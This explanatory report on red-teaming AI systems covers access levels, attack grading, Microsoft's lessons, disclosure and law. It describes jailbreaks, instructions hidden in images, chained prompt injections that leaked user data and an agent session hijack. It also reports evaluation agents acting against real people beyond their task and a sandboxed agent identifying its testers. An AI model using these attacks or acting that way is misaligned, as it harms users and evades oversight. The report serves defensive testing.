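A team with only the public interface is in much the same position as an outside attacker. If an attack fails, the team often can't tell which part of the system stopped it. With access to the system's internals, the team can find out, and with access to the weights and training records, it can also test what the model learned.

| Access | What the team can test | What remains uncertain |
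|---|---|---|
| Interface alone | Jailbreaks, leaks through the chat, filter errors, variation between runs | Which part failed; whether a rare trigger exists |
| System internals, such as prompts, logs, search index and tool permissions | Each source, filter and tool separately, and the complete context behind a failure | What the model learned in training |
| Weights and training records | History of the model file, memorised text, signs of a backdoor | Backdoors that known methods miss |

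Each level adds to the one before it. A team that had the weights but never saw the finished assistant would miss the faulty email tool.

The law firm Burges Salmon describes a case in which OpenAI gave UK AISI unusually deep access to test the safeguards on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for a user. UK AISI received versions of the models that try to help with any request, along with the written reasoning of the monitor that looks for misuse. With a version that doesn't refuse, testers can study the outer safeguards without getting past the model's own training. The monitor's reasoning can show them why it flagged one message and missed another. UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. No second team ran the same tests through the interface alone, so nobody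 knows how many of these vulnerabilities it would have found.

Deeper access also creates risks, because a tester with a copy of the weights can lose them. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts on this problem and produced a matrix of access types and their risks. The shop faces a smaller version of the problem, because testers who read all 20,000 old support chats will see thousands of customers' private details. The shop should give them made-up records wherever those will do.

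A report should also state what access each attack needed. An injection that works only for someone who has read the system prompt is still a flaw, but it is less urgent than one any customer could write.

### Running, grading and repeating the attacks

OWASP advises checking that the safeguards work in normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise the team can't distinguish a safeguard that failed under attack from one that nobody had switched on. For agents, the team also creates ordinary problems, such as a tool that returns errors or a nearly full context, and checks that the agent can't alter its own logs.

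OWASP grades a successful attack on an agent by how much the agent can do without approval, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. By these measures, a false entry in the assistant's notes is worse than the same false statement in a single reply. Detection also matters. If the shop holds every refund for a day and an alert reaches an employee within an hour, the shop may reasonably accept the remaining risk, but the same alert does little good after the assistant has emailed an address to a stranger.

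The team's report should explain how to reproduce each failure. After the repair, the team repeats the original attack and tries variations on it, since the shop may have blocked only the exact wording in the report. It should also confirm that harmless requests still work. A few repeats may not show whether the repair worked. If an attack originally succeeded in three of 20 runs and the repair did nothing, the attack would still fail in all of ten new runs about 20% of the time, and in all of 30 new runs less than 1% of the time.

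### Why untested parts belong among the findings

If the shop's testers run out of time before testing the assistant's memory, their report can list memory as untested instead of leaving it out. Somebody then has to decide whether to pay for another week of testing, switch the feature off or accept the risk.

OWASP recommends agreeing on minimum coverage in advance, including which parts the team will test, how thoroughly and with how many attacks. Any gap then shows up as a shortfall against the plan. Without this agreement, a supplier would have an incentive to refuse to let testers examine its search index, because it would get a cleaner report than a supplier that cooperates.

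A gap in testing may affect only part of a component. A team may have tested the chat only in English, or the email tool only with the filter switched off. The team should report each limit, and the reason for it, beside the results it affects.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

The Microsoft team finds risks, and the product teams have to fix them. A separate office for responsible AI helps define which content counts as harmful, and partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep benchmarks apart from red teaming because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that are already defined. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they can't reveal a new kind of harm or one specific to a product.

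In one operation, for example, the team tested whether a model could run a telephone scam by itself. Testers jailbroke the model, gave it information about persuasion and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. They produced a working demonstration of an automated scammer that could hold a conversation. The operation showed that someone could build such a system, but it did not measure how many people would fall for it.

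The team found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. Optimised attacks usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. One model that accepts both text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions were in the image. In another operation, testers extracted private user data from a product by combining several prompt injections, all written by hand.

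Microsoft began releasing AI products faster than people could test them manually, so its red team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that automates parts of the testing. PyRIT produces variations on a prompt, carries out attacks over several turns and scores the replies. It can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it succeeds. Testers still choose the goal and decide which risks deserve attention.

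People also have to judge many of the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can grade simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has had to ask experts. In a test of bias, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender, then labelled 50 images for each prompt by hand. With 50 images, the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a strong stereotype but not a slight one.

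In other operations, testers played users who had lost a relative or were thinking about harming themselves. The team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a model to give harmful content to someone who never sought it than to someone who worked to get it, yet most researchers assume an attacker. Testers who read disturbing material all day also need to be able to stop and to get mental health support.

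Human judgment also matters when testing models in different languages. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The safety training had been only in English, but refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four are widely used, so the result may not hold for languages with little text online. Translating an English test also doesn't account for cultural differences in what counts as harmful.

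Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be finished. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. They draw on wide experience but illustrate their lessons with five chosen cases. They don't report what share of the team's findings led to repairs, or measure how automated testing compares with manual testing.

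### The criticism that red teams look in the wrong place

Red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, but AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in something they have already built. Majumdar and colleagues argue that this is too late and that red teaming should cover seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the beginning, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. While the system is in use, the team would check whether anyone would notice its behaviour slowly getting worse. At the end, the team would ask what happens to the stored data and to the people who relied on the system.

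Such a team might have asked the kitchen shop at the outset why a support assistant needs to send email. If nobody had a good answer, the shop could have left the email tool out, and the coffee-machine attack would have been impossible. A team hired after the launch can still recommend removing the tool, but by then the shop has paid for it and customers may be using it.

A harsher criticism is that red teaming mainly serves to reassure people. Michael Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether it was a "silver bullet or security theater". Majumdar and colleagues note that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for success. A company that spends an afternoon trying known jailbreaks and one that spends three months attacking a whole product can therefore both announce that they have red teamed their AI. Majumdar and colleagues consider the exercise performative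 unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems.

Microsoft's work is a partial answer to the criticism that red teams examine only models. Its team attacks whole products, poses as ordinary users and consults social scientists. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks aimed only at a model may not work on the finished product. But the objection about timing still applies, because most of the cases they describe concern products or models that already exist.

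Red teaming can get flaws fixed, which is the best reply to the charge that it offers empty reassurance. Burges Salmon reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled a user's session remotely and impersonated that user. CAISI's attack combined conventional software flaws with a hijacking of the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Companies are more likely to publicise a success like this than a report they ignored, so this case doesn't show what red teaming usually achieves.

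A team with a wider remit has less time for each part of it. With three weeks to examine the shop's business case, staff incentives, training data and software, it would probably do none of it well. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would be hard to coordinate, and that methods from cybersecurity may not all transfer to AI. It seems more practical to keep the attack test narrow and to hold a separate review before development starts, carried out by people with the authority to cancel the project. Anyone who suspects that a red-team exercise was for show can ask what the organisation changed because of it.

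### Keeping an agent inside the test

Testing an agent can harm people who are not involved in the test, as UK AISI discovered in July 2026 when agents in a cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute finished a first phase of security work around the beginning of October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and was able to resume most testing.

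UK AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and one change tightens them for cyber ranges too. The institute says testers must actively justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Such controls can let an agent download a program from an approved site but stop it from posting messages there.

Another change is live monitoring of each run, which is meant to flag or block actions that go beyond the task. In July, about three days passed between the agents' first unsanctioned actions and the alert that exposed them. Blocking matters because an agent can do a great deal before a person reads an alert.

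The institute's evaluation designers now also have to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could reach. They check that each task's instructions are correct and that the task can be solved in the intended way.

Containment has to limit what an agent can learn as well as what it can do, because an agent that can find out who is testing it has a good clue that it is in a test. In April 2026, UK AISI reported running the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, as an experiment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

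Developers need containment before release too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls for sandboxes during research and close monitoring once employees start using a model.

Tighter containment can make a test less realistic. For example, an agent without internet access may fail a task that a real attacker would complete. The kitchen shop can avoid much of this problem because its assistant needs little. The testers can use a full copy of the system with made-up customers, a spending limit and an email tool that delivers every message to one test mailbox, whatever address the model supplies.

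Testers also have to clean up after a test. After the July incident, UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted. The shop's testers should delete the pages they planted, the copies in the search index and any notes the assistant made from them. They should also keep their test conversations out of the next fine-tuning set, because training on them may poison the model.

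### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately, gives the vendor time to write a patch and then publishes the details. Publication does limited harm because users can install the patch. An AI developer that learns of a jailbreak may be able to block it, but similar ones often remain. CSET adds that flaws in machine-learning models can be easy to exploit even when they are hard to identify precisely.

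In September 2025, NCSC and UK AISI considered how far ordinary disclosure methods could help. Professional Security reports that they built on NCSC's existing guidance for software and AISI's experience judging a Gray Swan competition. They proposed principles for programmes that pay people to find ways past a model's safeguards, and for programmes that only give people a way to report what they find.

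According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a disclosure programme should clearly define what counts as a success. Before inviting reports, the developer should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it already knows about, so that it doesn't pay outsiders to report them. Each report should be easy to track, for example through a unique identifier, and easy to reproduce. For a language model, that means recording the exact version, the settings, the whole conversation and how often the attack worked.

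NCSC and UK AISI warned that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They also left open how much to make public and how to deal with two other difficulties. A developer may not know how its customers use a model, which makes it difficult to judge how serious a bypass is. Some attacks work on several companies' models, so one report may concern developers who never received it.

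Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A company with a general policy might still accept a report about a jailbreak, but a researcher can't be sure of that, or of being safe from legal action. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

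Majumdar and colleagues support a proposal for coordination centres that would pass each report to everyone affected. Reports would carry tags, so that Meta could subscribe to reports about a particular Llama model and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. The proposal also includes standard report forms and legal protection for people who test in good faith.

Until such a system exists, testers can give different people different amounts of detail. The developer needs everything required to reproduce the attack. Businesses that use the model need to know which versions are affected, what an attacker could achieve and how to limit the damage. The public can learn what kind of flaw it is and how often the attack worked without seeing the text that triggers it. A deadline still helps because it prevents a developer from keeping the problem quiet indefinitely. However,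 it doesn't guarantee a repair, as Ahmed and colleagues found with their method for extracting books.

A business that uses the model doesn't always have to wait for the developer. The kitchen shop, for example, can restrict its email tool on the day it receives the report.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most specific rules. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must have measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err (model evasion), confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but the general duty to resist outsiders should cover it, so testing only the named attacks would be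 risky.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. Even once the duties apply, Article 15(5) doesn't specify how many attacks to run or what success rate is acceptable. Technical standards may supply some of that detail, but the company and its testers have to decide the rest and be able to defend their choices.

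Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, and must report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They concern the model and its developer, so they do not cover testing the wiki, email tool and search index that another company connects to the model, a gap that Majumdar and colleagues complain about.

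The recruiter's tool that scores CVs would probably count as high-risk, but the kitchen shop's support assistant almost certainly wouldn't. If the shop has customers in the EU, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation still requires it to keep personal data appropriately secure and, where appropriate, to test the protections regularly. The regulation doesn't mention red teaming, but an assistant that can look up addresses is an obvious thing to test.

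The UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Under the code, developers are to test models and systems before release, and organisations that run AI systems are to test them before deployment, with the developer's help. The code recommends independent testers with relevant skills and calls for a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code in April 2025, and later a European standard, EN 304 223. A customer can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. The tester still has to choose the attacks and decide how much testing is enough.

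Britain may add legal duties. In October 2026, the UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The government is considering how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It says it will work out the details of these plans with members of parliament, technical experts and the operators affected. A tester who already records near misses, such as an injection that failed only because an employee noticed it, would be well prepared for such a rule.

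In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NIST's guidance on managing AI risks is voluntary. Some states have passed their own laws. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It doesn't require a business like the kitchen shop to red team a support assistant. A US company that wants to see a supplier's test results, or to run its own tests on the supplier's system, should therefore put both rights in the contract.
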